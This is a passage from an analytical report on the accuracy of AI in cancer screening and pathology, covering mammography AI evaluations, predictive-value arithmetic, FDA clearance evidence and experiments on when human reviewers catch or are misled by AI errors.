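The developers traced most of the false alarms to tumours that looked aggressive but had not spread. The result also depended heavily on the mix of patients. Of the 300 patients without spread, 107 had very early adenocarcinomas, which rarely reach the lymph nodes, and the model raised only four false alarms among them. It raised 91 among the other 193 patients, so its specificity in this group was 53%. A hospital that treats many early tumours would get a higher overall specificity from the same model, even though doctors need the least help with those patients.

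The developers also propose that when the model is confident a biopsy is malignant, the case could skip review by a second pathologist. They decided in advance that at least 99% of such predictions had to be correct, but they chose the score threshold using data from the prospective patients. At that threshold the model selected 172 of the 250 biopsies, and all 172 were malignant. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they picked the threshold to produce such a result. Even without that problem, 172 correct predictions would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 1.7%. The threshold needs testing on new patients, preferably at another hospital.

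### Google's mammography AI and 39 months of follow-up

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Google's system on stored mammograms from 115,973 women at five NHS screening services. The researchers counted every cancer found within 39 months, a period that included the next three-yearly screen. The AI had a sensitivity of 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. Its specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3% against 95.2%.

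Google presents its software as better than a specialist, but its sensitivity was only 54%. The figure is this low because of which cancers the researchers counted.

| How the cancer came to light | Cancers | Share the AI flagged at the original screen |
|---|---|---|
| At the original screen | 876 | 91.3% |
| Between screens (interval cancer) | 336 | 25.0% |
| At the next screen | 789 | 25.1% |
| All | 2,001 | 54.1% |

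If Kelly and colleagues had counted only the cancers that human readers caught at screening, they would have reported a sensitivity of 91.3% for the same software on the same images. That figure is too high because it excludes the cancers those readers missed. The 54.1% is too strict a measure because it also counts cancers that doctors found up to three years later. Some of these must have been invisible at the original screen, or had not yet begun, so no reader could have scored 100%. Buyers therefore need to check each study's follow-up before comparing one product's 91% with another's 54%.

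The interval cancers matter most to the women concerned, because two human readers had cleared their scans. The AI flagged 25% of these cancers, or about 84. It marked the correct breast in 88% of those cases but the exact lesion in only 58%. If a flag is in the wrong place, the assessment clinic might examine harmless tissue and send the woman home. The 25% also counts every flagged cancer as a recall, though in practice an arbitrator could have overruled the AI. A companion study examined arbitration.

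The small difference in specificity also meant that the AI would have raised about a fifth more false alarms than the first reader. Among women attending for the first time, it would have recalled 7.1%, compared with the first reader's 11.8%, and it detected slightly more cancers. But among women who had been screened before, it would have recalled more than the human readers did. Readers can compare a new mammogram with the woman's earlier ones, while this system analysed only the four current images.

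Kelly and colleagues found no consistent disadvantage for any ethnic or social group, but some groups were too small for a firm answer. For example, only 21 women of mixed ethnicity had cancer. The researchers estimate that a reliable comparison needs 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group, or 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. For a rare cancer, reaching that number in every group would probably take a large international collection of cases.

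The standalone sensitivities of an AI and a clinician also don't show whether they miss the same cancers. Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing the second human reader with the AI. Before arbitration, the human-AI pair caught 231 cancers that the two humans had missed, and missed 40 that the two humans had caught.

### The same software at 12 live sites

In the winter of 2023–24, the researchers connected the system to 12 screening sites in London and ran it silently on images from 9,266 women. The AUC for individual breasts was 0.98, the same as on the stored images with a comparable reference standard. But after about two weeks, the AI would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service, where the first readers recalled 3.8%, and 12.3% at the other, where they recalled 5.3%.

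The cause was distribution shift, a difference between the cases the software is used on and those its developers used to set it up. The team had chosen the operating points using images from around 2016, and services had since bought newer machines. Signs of this problem were already visible in the stored images, where the AI's recall rate was 10.9% on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% on an older one. Human readers' specificity had also risen, and the mix of cases had changed.

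The AUC did not reveal the problem because it depends only on the order in which the software ranks cases. If every score rises by ten points, the order stays the same, but many more women have scores above a fixed threshold. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would have seen nothing wrong while the AI flagged two to three times as many women as its readers did.

Kelly and colleagues then raised the thresholds, aiming to keep the AI's recall rate no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. They succeeded at the first service, where the AI recalled 6.7% of women and the first reader recalled 4.7%. At the second service, the AI still recalled 10.0%, compared with 4.7% for the first reader.

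In Google's own account, *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, Xi and Golden (2026) count finding the shift as a success of the live run. That is fair, since the run exposed the fault before it could affect any patient. The finding also suggests that every service needs its own silent period, and probably another whenever it replaces its machines.

This shift was relatively easy to spot because it produced too many flags. If a new machine had lowered the scores instead, recalls would have fallen, which might have looked like an improvement. The missed cancers would have emerged over the following months and years. Monitoring is even harder for rare cancers. A pathology department that sees two or three thymic tumours a year could use a faulty classifier for a long time before noticing the problem from its own results.

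### Prevalence and false alarms

The PPV falls as cancer becomes rarer, as the earlier mammogram example showed. Bayes' theorem gives the size of the fall:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The numerator is the share of people who have cancer and are flagged. The denominator adds the share who are flagged but don't have cancer. The table below shows the results for a million people and a test with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

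| Prevalence | Correct flags | False alarms | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 475,000 | 25,000 | 95% | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% | 99.95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% | 99.995% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 49,995 | 0.19% | 99.9995% |

In the first row, half the cases are cancers, as in many test sets. In the last row, there are more than 500 false alarms for each correct flag. Raising sensitivity to 100% would increase the PPV there only from 0.19% to 0.20%. For half of the flags to be correct, specificity would have to be about 99.99%.

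In *Screening mammography performance according to breast density*, an AI had a specificity of 96.1% in women with non-dense breasts, but only 3.0% of its flags were correct because there were fewer than two cancers per 1,000 examinations. The radiologists' flags were correct less often, at 0.9%.

Screening services manage a low positive predictive value (PPV) by testing in stages. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers a German programme in which 6.2 of every 1,000 women were found to have breast cancer. Radiologists recalled 41.9 per 1,000, and about 15% of those women had cancer. Doctors then took biopsies from 10.4 per 1,000, and about 60% of those women had it. Each stage leaves a group in which a higher share of women have cancer, and a low PPV at the start is tolerable if the follow-up test is quick and safe.

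The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common the cancer is among the cases tested. If a classifier analyses only tumours that surgeons have removed from the thymus, thymic cancer will be common among its cases. But if a laboratory ran a detector for a very rare tumour on every biopsy as a precaution, nearly all of its flags would be wrong. Pathologists might well start to dismiss them, including the occasional correct one.

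### A 99.8% negative predictive value

Low prevalence has the opposite effect on negative results, making almost any test look reassuring. In 2025 a UCLA team compared Transpara, a commercial mammography AI, with the radiologists who originally read 26,693 screening mammograms without it. AuntMinnie's *AI interpretation leads to high NPV, recall rates in breast imaging* gives the results at two thresholds. The higher threshold flagged only examinations that the software rated "elevated risk", and the lower one also flagged those rated "intermediate risk".

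| | Radiologists | AI, higher threshold | AI, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 88.6% | 74.4% | 94.0% |
| Specificity | 93.3% | 86.3% | 58.6% |
| Recall rate | 7.2% | 14.0% | 41.8% |
| NPV | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Cancers missed (estimate) | 18 | 41 | 10 |

The estimates in the last row are calculated from the published sensitivity, specificity and recall rate, which are consistent only if about 0.6% of the examinations, or roughly 160, involved cancer. At the higher threshold, the AI would have missed about 41 of these cancers and the radiologists about 18. The NPVs differ by only a tenth of a percentage point because the missed cancers are a small share of the more than 20,000 negative results. Even a program that labelled every examination negative would have had an NPV of 99.4%.

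*AI Helps Achieve Higher Negative Predictive Value, Recall Rates* (Imaging Technology News, 2025) reports that senior author Hannah Milch and her colleagues concluded that the AI could safely triage negative examinations. At the lower threshold they have a reasonable case, because the software cleared 58% of the mammograms while missing fewer cancers than the radiologists did. The evidence for this is the 94% sensitivity rather than the negative predictive value, which was almost as high at the threshold where the AI missed a quarter of the cancers.

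The comparison probably favours the radiologists somewhat. The team counted cancers that a state registry recorded within a year of screening, and the radiologists had decided which women to recall. If only the AI had flagged a slow-growing cancer, that flag would have counted as a false alarm unless someone diagnosed the cancer within the year. The AI also had no access to earlier mammograms.

### "About 3 times out of 10,000"

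At a Crain's New York Business panel in March 2026, the heads of several New York hospital systems discussed letting AI read images without a radiologist, with radiologists checking only the abnormal results. David Lubarsky, who runs the Westchester Medical Center Health Network, said that the AI his network uses was better than human beings. He said that for women not at high risk, a negative result is "wrong only about 3 times out of 10,000".

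This amounts to an NPV of 99.97%. Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace*, which reported the remark, cites no study to support it and omits how common cancer was among these women, which is essential for judging the claim. If 60 in 10,000 had cancer, as at UCLA, and the AI cleared nine-tenths of all the women, it would have missed about 3 of the 60, for an excellent sensitivity of around 95%. If only 15 in 10,000 had cancer, the same error rate would mean a sensitivity of about 82%. If the rate were 3 in 10,000, a program that cleared everyone would match Lubarsky's figure.

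The AI's negative results could therefore appear more reliable than the UCLA radiologists' simply because it read mammograms only from women who were not at high risk. By the estimates above, about 7 in 10,000 of the radiologists' negative results were wrong. If cancer had been half as common among their patients, fewer than 4 in 10,000 would have been wrong at the same sensitivity.

The length of follow-up can have an even larger effect. In the evaluation by Kelly and colleagues, Google's AI cleared roughly 108,000 women. If only the cancers that readers found at the original screen are counted, about 7 in 10,000 of those clearances were wrong. Adding interval cancers raises this to about 30, and also adding cancers found at the next screen raises it to about 85. Lubarsky's figure might be correct under some definition, but without that definition it doesn't justify removing the radiologist.

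Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, told Radiology Business that AI-only reading would immediately lead to patient harm and death. The article gives no figures to support this. Every screening method misses some cancers, including reading by radiologists. A useful comparison would show how many cancers AI alone and radiologists each miss among the same women over the same period.

### What regulatory clearance requires

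In the United States, most medical AI reaches the market through the FDA's 510(k) pathway, which requires a manufacturer to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* notes that this pathway does not require prospective testing in people. A device without a suitable predecessor can use the De Novo pathway, where its maker must show independently that it is safe and effective. The prostate tool with the delayed display took this route. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence.

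*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 AI devices cleared up to 2023, 97% of them through the 510(k) pathway. The FDA's summaries reported prospective data for 53 devices (about 8%) and a randomised trial for only six. Where the summaries gave a sample size, the median was 300. At the 0.6% prevalence of the UCLA study, 300 ordinary screening mammograms would contain about two cancers, so a sample of that size needs extra cancers to measure sensitivity.

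Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined 903 devices and found clinical performance studies for about half. For another quarter of the devices, the manufacturers had stated that there was no such study.

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026), Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues looked for registered trials of every AI device on the FDA's list up to December 2025. They linked 34 devices to a trial, and 30 of those trials were prospective. In radiology, which includes most cancer imaging, the total was 3 out of 1,059 devices. Across all specialties, only three devices had a trial that mainly aimed to measure outcomes such as deaths or serious illness. The FDA's list had grown to 1,614 devices by September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current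 State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026).

The count by Abulibdeh and colleagues is probably too low. They found trials mainly through links in the FDA's summaries, which are likely to miss studies that hospitals or universities ran after clearance. Industry sponsored 32 of the 34 trials, which fits that explanation. Many devices on the list also do modest jobs, such as improving image quality, for which a trial that counts deaths would make little sense. But the lack of outcome data is harder to excuse for software that decides whether a second person looks at a mammogram, because that decision can affect whether someone finds a cancer in time.

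Some evidence links prior testing to fewer problems later. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed the same 903 devices as Windecker and colleagues. Manufacturers recalled (withdrew or corrected) 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. However, only 43 devices were recalled, and the link became weaker and uncertain once the researchers accounted for other differences, such as whether the product included hardware.

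Clearance also applies to a product as the manufacturer describes it, but its accuracy depends partly on where it is installed. The UCLA system had FDA clearance, yet its recall rate would have been 14% or 42%, depending on which of its two thresholds the hospital chose. To measure a cleared product's accuracy on its own machines and patients, a hospital has to run it first without showing clinicians its results, and follow up the patients it marks as negative.

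## How much a human reviewer can add as the AI becomes more accurate

Once a hospital knows how accurate the software is on its own patients, it can work out how good a reviewer must be to improve on it. Call the AI's accuracy *a*, the reviewer's catch rate *c* and the wrongful override rate *s*. The AI is right in a share *a* of cases, and the reviewer spoils a fraction *s* of those. It is wrong in the remaining 1 − *a*, and the reviewer corrects a fraction *c* of those. Together:

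accuracy of AI plus reviewer = *a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

This is higher than *a* only if (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *as*, which means

*c*/*s* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

The right-hand side is the number of correct outputs for every wrong one. It is 9 when the AI is 90% accurate, 49 at 98% and 99 at 99%. The reviewer can do harm by overriding a correct output, and a more accurate AI produces more correct outputs per error. For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to recall a woman, the condition means that more than half of the reviewer's overrides must be right.

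The table shows the results for 10,000 cases with a hypothetical reviewer who corrects 30% of the AI's errors and wrongly changes 1% of its correct outputs, a ratio of 30.

| AI accuracy | Ratio needed | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Accuracy with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 300 | 90 | 92.1% |
| 98% | 49 | 60 | 98 | 97.6% |
| 99% | 99 | 30 | 99 | 98.3% |

The same reviewer improves the first AI's results but worsens those of the other two. Review starts to make results worse once the AI's accuracy exceeds about 96.8%.

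Real reviewers may reach that point sooner. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), radiologists checked first readings made by either an AI or another radiologist. They corrected 213 of 446 wrong readings and overturned 68 of 1,314 correct ones, which raised accuracy from 74.7% to 82.9%. They were about 9 times as likely to correct a wrong reading as to overturn a correct one, so at the same rates their review would stop helping once the first reader was about 90% accurate. These figures combine AI and human first readers, and cancer was far more common than in ordinary screening.

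A reviewer could respond to a better AI by overruling it less. But if the reviewer still caught the same share of the AI's errors, the share of correct diagnoses they wrongly overruled would have to fall elevenfold for them to keep breaking even as the AI improved from 90% to 99% accuracy. People do not seem to adjust that much. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, research on diagnostic automation suggests that people rely more on a more reliable system, but less than its reliability warrants. A reviewer who never overruled the AI would match its accuracy, but the review would be purely symbolic.

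An expert reviewer has more room to help with rare cancers. The thymic tumour classifier identified the correct subtype in 77.7% of cases, so a reviewer would need a ratio of only about 3.5 to improve on it. A pathologist who has never seen a thymic tumour might still fall short of that ratio, and replacing one wrong subtype with another would not improve accuracy.

### Giving a missed cancer more weight

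The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but a missed cancer usually does more harm than a needless recall. Suppose one missed cancer counts as much as *W* needless recalls. In the invented screening example from the first section, the AI cleared 942 women, two of whom had cancer, and flagged 58, eight of whom had it.

Among the cleared women, the reviewer can find a missed cancer or needlessly recall someone healthy. Review of this group does more good than harm if *c*/*s* is above 940/(2*W*), where *c* and *s* are the reviewer's rates within the group. Among the flagged women, the reviewer can remove a false alarm or dismiss a real cancer. Review of this group does more good than harm if its own *c*/*s* is above 8*W*/50.

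| Needless recalls that equal one missed cancer | Ratio needed for cleared women | Ratio needed for flagged women |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 470 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 9.4 | 8 |
| 200 | 2.4 | 32 |

Changing the weight moves the two thresholds in opposite directions. With equal weights, a reviewer with a ratio of 30 should not check the cleared cases, because the extra recalls would far outnumber the extra cancers found. At a weight of 50, the same reviewer is useful for both cleared and flagged cases. At 200, the reviewer should still check the cleared cases but no longer dismiss flags.

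A service that mainly wants to avoid missing cancers can justify human review of a very accurate AI, even if the review lowers overall accuracy, but only if the reviewer finds some of the cancers that the AI missed.

### Errors that people and AI share

The catch rate may fall as the AI improves, because the errors that remain may be the ones people also make. For example, an AI might miss 20 cancers, ten obvious to a radiologist and ten very faint. If the radiologist would find nine of the obvious ones and two of the faint ones, the catch rate is 55%. If a new version of the software finds all the obvious cancers, the same radiologist's catch rate drops to 20%.

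The size of this problem depends on how much the errors overlap. If an AI misses 10% of cancers and a radiologist misses 20%, and their errors are independent, both will miss 2%. The radiologist, reading alone, would then find 80% of the AI's misses. If both miss 8%, the radiologist would find only 20% of them. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) calls the difference between the actual overlap and the overlap expected by chance the excess joint error:

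excess joint error = P(both wrong) − P(human wrong) × P(AI wrong)

A human reviewer can add nothing in the first case and six percentage points in the second. Measuring this requires comparing the radiologist's errors with the AI's case by case. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), which proposes such an audit for hospitals, says that current reporting standards for clinical AI do not appear to require this comparison. It also cites a 2024 study by Jiang and colleagues, which found that mammographic lesions that were difficult for radiologists were also difficult for AI.

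The NHS evaluation of Google's software by Kelly and colleagues provides a rough check on whether human and AI errors are independent. The AI flagged 91% of the cancers that human readers had found at the original screen, but only 25% of the interval cancers, which those readers had missed. If the errors had been independent, the two shares would have been similar. Across both groups, the human readers had found about 90% of the cancers that the AI flagged, but only about 23% of those it missed (about 76 of 328). These figures exaggerate the overlap between human and AI errors, because some interval cancers were invisible at the original screen or had not yet begun.

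However, AI and human readers do not always miss the same cancers. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, the cancers that AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those that human readers missed. AI and humans had disagreed on all 26 cancers in that study, so it cannot show how often both miss the same cancer. But it suggests that each could partly make up for the other's weaknesses.

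### How often a reader meets an AI error

Screening readers could also become less vigilant and catch fewer of the cancers that the AI misses, because they rarely come across one. In a Norwegian study included in Zeng, Houssami and colleagues' *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), 957 of 122,969 examinations (0.78%) involved cancer, and the AI missed 212 of those cancers. At those rates, a reader who looks at 5,000 examinations a year would see about 39 with cancer, and the AI would miss about nine of them. The review's pooled estimate for the same threshold is that the AI misses a cancer in 0.12% of examinations, which would be six a year for this reader. The reader would also see roughly 500 false alarms a year.

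The cancers that the AI misses are among the examinations it has cleared. In the Norwegian data, about one examination in 128 involved cancer, but among the cleared examinations the rate was about one in 520. If the AI missed half as many cancers, that rate would fall to about one in 1,040. As the software improves, a human reader therefore has fewer cancers to find in the same number of cleared examinations.

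People miss a larger proportion of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a simulated baggage check cited by *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the proportion of targets that people missed. People stop searching sooner and become less willing to report a doubtful target, according to *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*.

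For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the routine work of 14 radiologists at a Boston hospital over nine months. This raised the share with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one session, in which half the cases had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in the clinic, so those seven were visible to someone who looked hard enough.

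The second session took place in a laboratory, where the radiologists knew they were in a study, so rarity might not explain the whole difference. But if anything, they should have been more careful with real patients in the clinic. Evans and colleagues also noted that this flaw was unavoidable, since radiologists would notice at once if half of their screening patients had cancer.

These findings are about spotting rare cancers among many images, whereas a reviewer of AI looks for rare errors in its output. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of review more directly. Participants recruited online searched for a T among L-shaped letters while a simulated AI drew a box around any T it had supposedly found. The AI was right 50% to 95% of the time, depending on the group.

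When the AI boxed the wrong letter and there was no T, people with the 50% accurate AI nearly always noticed the mistake. People with the 95% accurate AI noticed it significantly less often, although they only had to look inside the box. When the AI missed a T, people found it less than 70% of the time, regardless of the AI's accuracy. People working without AI found about 74% of the Ts.

The evidence that accuracy itself lowers the catch rate is weaker than the evidence that people overlook an AI's misses. At 95% accuracy, each participant saw only two errors of each kind. In a second, larger experiment by Matzen and colleagues, catch rates again tended to fall as accuracy rose, but the difference could have been due to chance. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* found that people rejected wrong advice less often when it came from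 a more reliable system, but only with one of two display designs. None of the participants in these experiments were diagnosing cancer.

Vigilance may also fade quickly after an error. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised AI agents whose work sometimes contained hidden defects. They fixed 12 of 24 defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but a screening reader may go through hundreds of correct clearances between one missed cancer and the next, and may not learn of a miss until the cancer is diagnosed years later.

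The low-prevalence effect is hard to remove. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several failed attempts, including forcing people to wait before answering and showing them which parts of an image they had not looked at. The researchers instead added extra images with known targets and told people afterwards where each target was. In a letter-search task with 102 students, this helped them find more of the real targets. The benefit depended on how closely the added targets resembled the real ones, which would be a problem for rare cancers with few examples to practise on.

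If a pathologist reviews two or three thymic tumours a year, the classifier would name the wrong subtype about once every two years. Each case is unusual enough to get careful attention, but the pathologist has almost no opportunity to learn what the AI's errors look like.

### Do pairs beat the better of the two?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments that tested people working with AI against people alone and AI alone. It measured differences with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two groups in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23).

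The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did, the pair outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI did, the pair did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In one of the experiments, an AI identified fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people managed 55%, and the pair reached 69%. The same experimenters also used an AI that classified birds with 73% accuracy. People were right 81% of the time on that task, and the pair reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

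This fits the formula, since a weaker reviewer would tend to have a lower ratio of catches to wrongful overrides and so face a higher threshold. But the experiments varied widely, and many were not about medicine. Using the better of two measured scores as the standard also sets it slightly too high, because that score may be partly due to luck.

Newer AI has not changed the pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most of the experiments did not test the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues checked the agents' work themselves, but for only 30 papers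 at each stage.

Medical studies suggest the same. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 70 clinicians, whose diagnostic accuracy was 75% without AI and 82% or 85% with it, depending on the workflow. The AI alone reached 90%. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that adding a clinician did not always improve on the AI alone. Both studies tested diagnosis with language models, but a clinician reading a cancer image has different opportunities to notice a mistake.

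Studies of cancer imaging often don't compare AI alone with AI plus a clinician, which is the comparison a hospital needs when deciding whether to keep the human reviewer. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pooled 23 studies and found that clinicians' sensitivity was 66% without AI and 79% with it, while specificity rose from 82% to 87%. The review described the overall improvement as not statistically significant. Even a clear improvement in these figures would show only that AI helps clinicians.

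### A reviewer who knows something the AI does not

The case against human review is much weaker if the reviewer has different information. A radiologist may be able to compare a mammogram with one from three years earlier, or know that the woman has had surgery on that breast. If a scar looks just like a tumour in the current images, an AI that sees only those images can't tell them apart, however good it becomes at analysing them, but a radiologist who knows about the operation might recognise the scar at once.

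With such a reviewer, the catch rate could even rise as the AI improves. Suppose an AI makes 15 errors in 1,000 cases. Ten involve faint signs that the reviewer also misreads, and five happen because the AI lacks the patient's history. If the reviewer corrects four of those five, the catch rate is 4 out of 15, or 27%. If a new version of the AI eliminated the ten faint-sign errors, the reviewer would catch four of the remaining five, or 80%.

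A reviewer with good outside information can also meet the very high threshold for an accurate AI. If earlier images lead a radiologist to correct 30% of the AI's errors and overrule only 0.2% of its correct outputs, the ratio of the two rates is 150, well above the 99 needed at 99% accuracy. The pair then reaches 99.1% accuracy and makes about a tenth fewer errors than the AI alone.

The NHS evaluation provides some evidence that human readers can add more when they have information the AI lacks. Google's AI, which analysed only the current mammograms, did better on recalls relative to human readers at a woman's first screen than at later ones, when the readers had earlier images to consult. But the two groups of women also differ in other ways.

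In the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, readers who lacked the women's medical histories raised far more false alarms than the radiologists who had originally screened them and knew about earlier biopsies and any symptoms. The high share of cancers in the study set probably contributed too, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the missing history.

People and AI can also make different errors when they have the same information. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study in which groups of several people and several AI systems gave the most reliable diagnoses, because the people and the AI could make up for each other's failures. The study used written case descriptions instead of real patients, and it combined several opinions rather than having one clinician check a finished result.

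Extra information, such as earlier mammograms, helps only if the reviewer looks at it before signing off on the AI's output. The advantage may also be temporary, since developers can train software to compare earlier images and read patient records. It should last longest where the reviewer can obtain new evidence, for instance by ordering an ultrasound scan or a molecular test.

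## Experiments in which clinicians receive wrong AI advice

To know whether review improves on the AI, researchers must measure how often reviewers catch its errors, but routine work provides too few errors to measure this quickly. At the pooled rate reported by Zeng and colleagues, researchers would need about 10,000 screening mammograms to observe readers on 12 cancers that the AI missed. Many researchers therefore choose cases with known diagnoses, arrange for the AI's output to be wrong on some of them, and do not tell the readers which.

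Some researchers make up the AI's output. Others alter a real system's recommendations or choose cases it got wrong. The most informative experiments also have the same clinicians read the same cases without AI, with several weeks between the two readings so that they are unlikely to remember the images.

### Wrong ratings on a mammogram

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with help from a supposed AI system. For each mammogram, the system suggested a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious the images look. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

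| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is the catch rate, and subtracting the middle column from 100% gives the wrongful override rate. With 70% of the suggestions right, a reviewer's catch rate had to be more than 2.3 times their wrongful override rate to improve on the system's accuracy. For the very experienced radiologists it was about 2.6 times, enough to raise accuracy from 70% to 71%. For the inexperienced ones the two rates were about equal, which would have lowered accuracy to 62%, so they would have done better to accept every suggestion.

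The gap of 60 percentage points among inexperienced readers is between mammograms shown with correct AI suggestions and different mammograms shown with wrong ones. It therefore doesn't isolate the harm done by wrong advice, although it is often read that way. The researchers acknowledged that they had no comparison with reading without AI, according to Diagnostic Imaging. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about 40 points and correct advice raised it by about 20.

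In a 2026 experiment in Milan by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues, six radiologists read 200 mammograms alone and then, at least a month later, with AI, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. The researchers had shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category, a change small enough to look plausible. The radiologists followed the altered advice in 65 of 180 readings (36%) when it appeared before they had decided, and wrongly revised their first opinion towards it in 61 of 180 (34%) when it appeared afterwards. Both rates were about half as high in a further session with heat maps.

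When wrong advice appeared first, the least experienced radiologists followed it in 41.7% of readings and the most experienced in 30.0%. Each group had two radiologists, and the difference is about seven readings out of 60, so the Milan results add little to the evidence that experience helps.

Many of the errors in both experiments might not have affected a patient. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation study in breast imaging, groups category 1 with 2 and category 4 with 5 because the paired categories have similar implications for care. A radiologist who follows the AI in rating a category 4 case as 5 makes an error that might not change the patient's care, but following it in rating the case as 3 may delay a biopsy.

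*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general willingness to take advice when uncertain.

### Cancers that the AI misses

Readers can check a wrong AI rating, but when the AI misses a cancer, they have to find it without a prompt. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Automation bias in action* with ten readers from the NHS screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 mammograms without AI, then the same 60 six weeks later with a commercial system made by Lunit. Cameras tracked their eyes in both rounds.

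The software had made the errors itself, but the researchers had chosen the cases so that errors were common. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 cases and raised a false alarm in another 14. It was right about the other 32, of which 26 were cancers.

On the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI (ten cancers found) to 39% with it (five or six found). On the 14 false alarms, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so readers cleared more of these healthy women after seeing the AI's wrong marks than before.

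This odd result may have arisen because readers took the low scores beside some false alarms as mild reassurance. The software marked any area that scored at least 10 out of 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy woman's mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without the AI. When the AI added three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10, only two readers marked anything. Her mammogram would have counted as negative under the threshold of 40 that Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used with Lunit's software.

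The readers may also have become less willing to recall anyone, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity, as happened here and in the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues. After seeing the AI's output, the radiologists in that study withdrew 168 of their own flags and added only six. In 57 of the withdrawals, the woman had cancer. Most withdrawals were in cases the radiologists had rated as borderline, and they seldom withdrew a flag for a finding they considered clearly suspicious.

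### Where the readers looked

In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, readers fixed their gaze on points in the image 0.44 times a second when the AI missed a cancer, compared with 0.47 without AI. When the AI raised a false alarm, the number of fixations did not change, but they were slightly shorter, at 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that gaze changed only when the AI was wrong, and that the researchers took the result on missed cancers as a sign that readers put less effort into searching.

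These differences are very small. The median reading time for cases without any marks was 25 seconds, so a rate lower by 0.03 fixations a second means a reduction of less than one fixation per case. It is hard to see how that alone could make the median reader miss four or five more cancers out of 14. Some readers probably looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it, although average fixation rates cannot confirm this.

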